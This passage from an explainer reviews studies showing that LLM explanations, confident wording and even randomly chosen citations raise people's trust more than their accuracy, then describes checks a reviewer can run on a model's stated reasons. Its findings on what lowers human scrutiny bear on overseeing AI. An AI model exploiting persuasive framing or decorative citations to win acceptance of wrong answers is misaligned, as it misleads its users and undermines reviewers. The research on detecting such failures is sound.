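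In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in the answers when the explanations were longer. The AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the version with no reasons, so the extra text made answers more convincing without making errors easier to spot.

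Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" matched the model's own probability. In those cases, readers were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but the readers' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

Other experiments also found that explanations raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In a separate test by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they also saw the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy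 only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on the AI system more when explanations were written to persuade or tell a story, largely in cases where the system was wrong.

A reader's sense that an explanation is good is weak evidence that the answer is right, but people give it too much weight. Participants in the exam study accepted 87% of the model's answers when they called its full reasoning helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues' figures imply that the answer was right in about 55% of the first group and 44% of the second, which gives the helpfulness judgment an AUROC of only about 0.55 for predicting correctness.

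Preferences for certain kinds of explanation can be just as misleading. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study liked written explanations best and thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate, although all the systems gave equally accurate advice.

### Visible contradictions

A contradiction gives readers a specific flaw to notice in an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain one. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would mean that only about half do. Readers need only simple arithmetic to find this failure of label support.

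Participants accepted most wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions may not have caused this difference, because they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short scenario, the model's moral judgement of the scenario and the reasoning behind that judgement, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

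| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement with the judgement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Participants spotted contradictions and invented details much more easily than missing steps, which leave nothing in the text to point to. Those who missed an error agreed with the judgement almost as much as those whose text had no errors (4.08 against 4.21). Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six models. The question about errors probably made participants read more carefully than usual, so everyday readers may miss more.

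A confident tone, with words like "definitely" and "obvious", lowered the share of participants who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%. Park and colleagues interpret this as reduced scrutiny. But the share averaged 58% for flawed texts, so both figures above apparently include texts without errors, and part of the drop could be a fall in false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which supports their interpretation.

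### Sources that people can check

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources had a better effect than explanations. Sources alone raised people's agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered their agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. When Theta gave both sources and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was 77%, so adding the explanation removed most of that reduction.

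Participants clicked on a source in only 26% of the cases that had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had found that the sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a model's references.

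Citations can raise trust even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were taken at random from other people's questions, though relevant links raised trust further. They checked a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers, and those who checked reported less trust. A fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), found a similar pattern. People who trusted the AI system more used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less (−0.29).

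A citation can also support a wrong answer, so checking that a source agrees with the model does not establish that the answer is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a citation supported the model's answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support. But physicians who had been right also adopted incorrect advice more often, 65% of the time with a supporting citation and 8% without one. The questions with and without supporting citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain all of these differences.

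### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can check an explanation's statements about the input against the input itself. For example, if the explanation says an email was labelled phishing because the sender's address is outside the bank's domain, the reviewer can look at the address in the email and look up the bank's real domain. To do this, the reviewer needs the original email and enough knowledge to recognise a false statement.

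The reviewer can also check whether the reasons fit the label by covering the label, reading the reasons and deciding which label they support, as Ovalle and colleagues' annotators did. This should make a contradiction like the one about Brazil harder to overlook, because the reviewer has to draw a conclusion before seeing the model's.

Neither check shows whether the model used the reasons it gave, or whether it left out evidence for the other label. Asking for arguments on both sides may reveal some of that evidence, but the reviewer still has to look for the rest in the input.

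The text of an explanation also can't show how reliable its reasoning is in other cases. In the earlier bank survey example, a careful reviewer could approve all 80 explanations because the sender's name matches the bank each time, even though 60 of the surveys are fake. To discover this, the reviewer would have to ask the bank whether it sent the surveys, or find out how often emails with a matching name had turned out to be fake.
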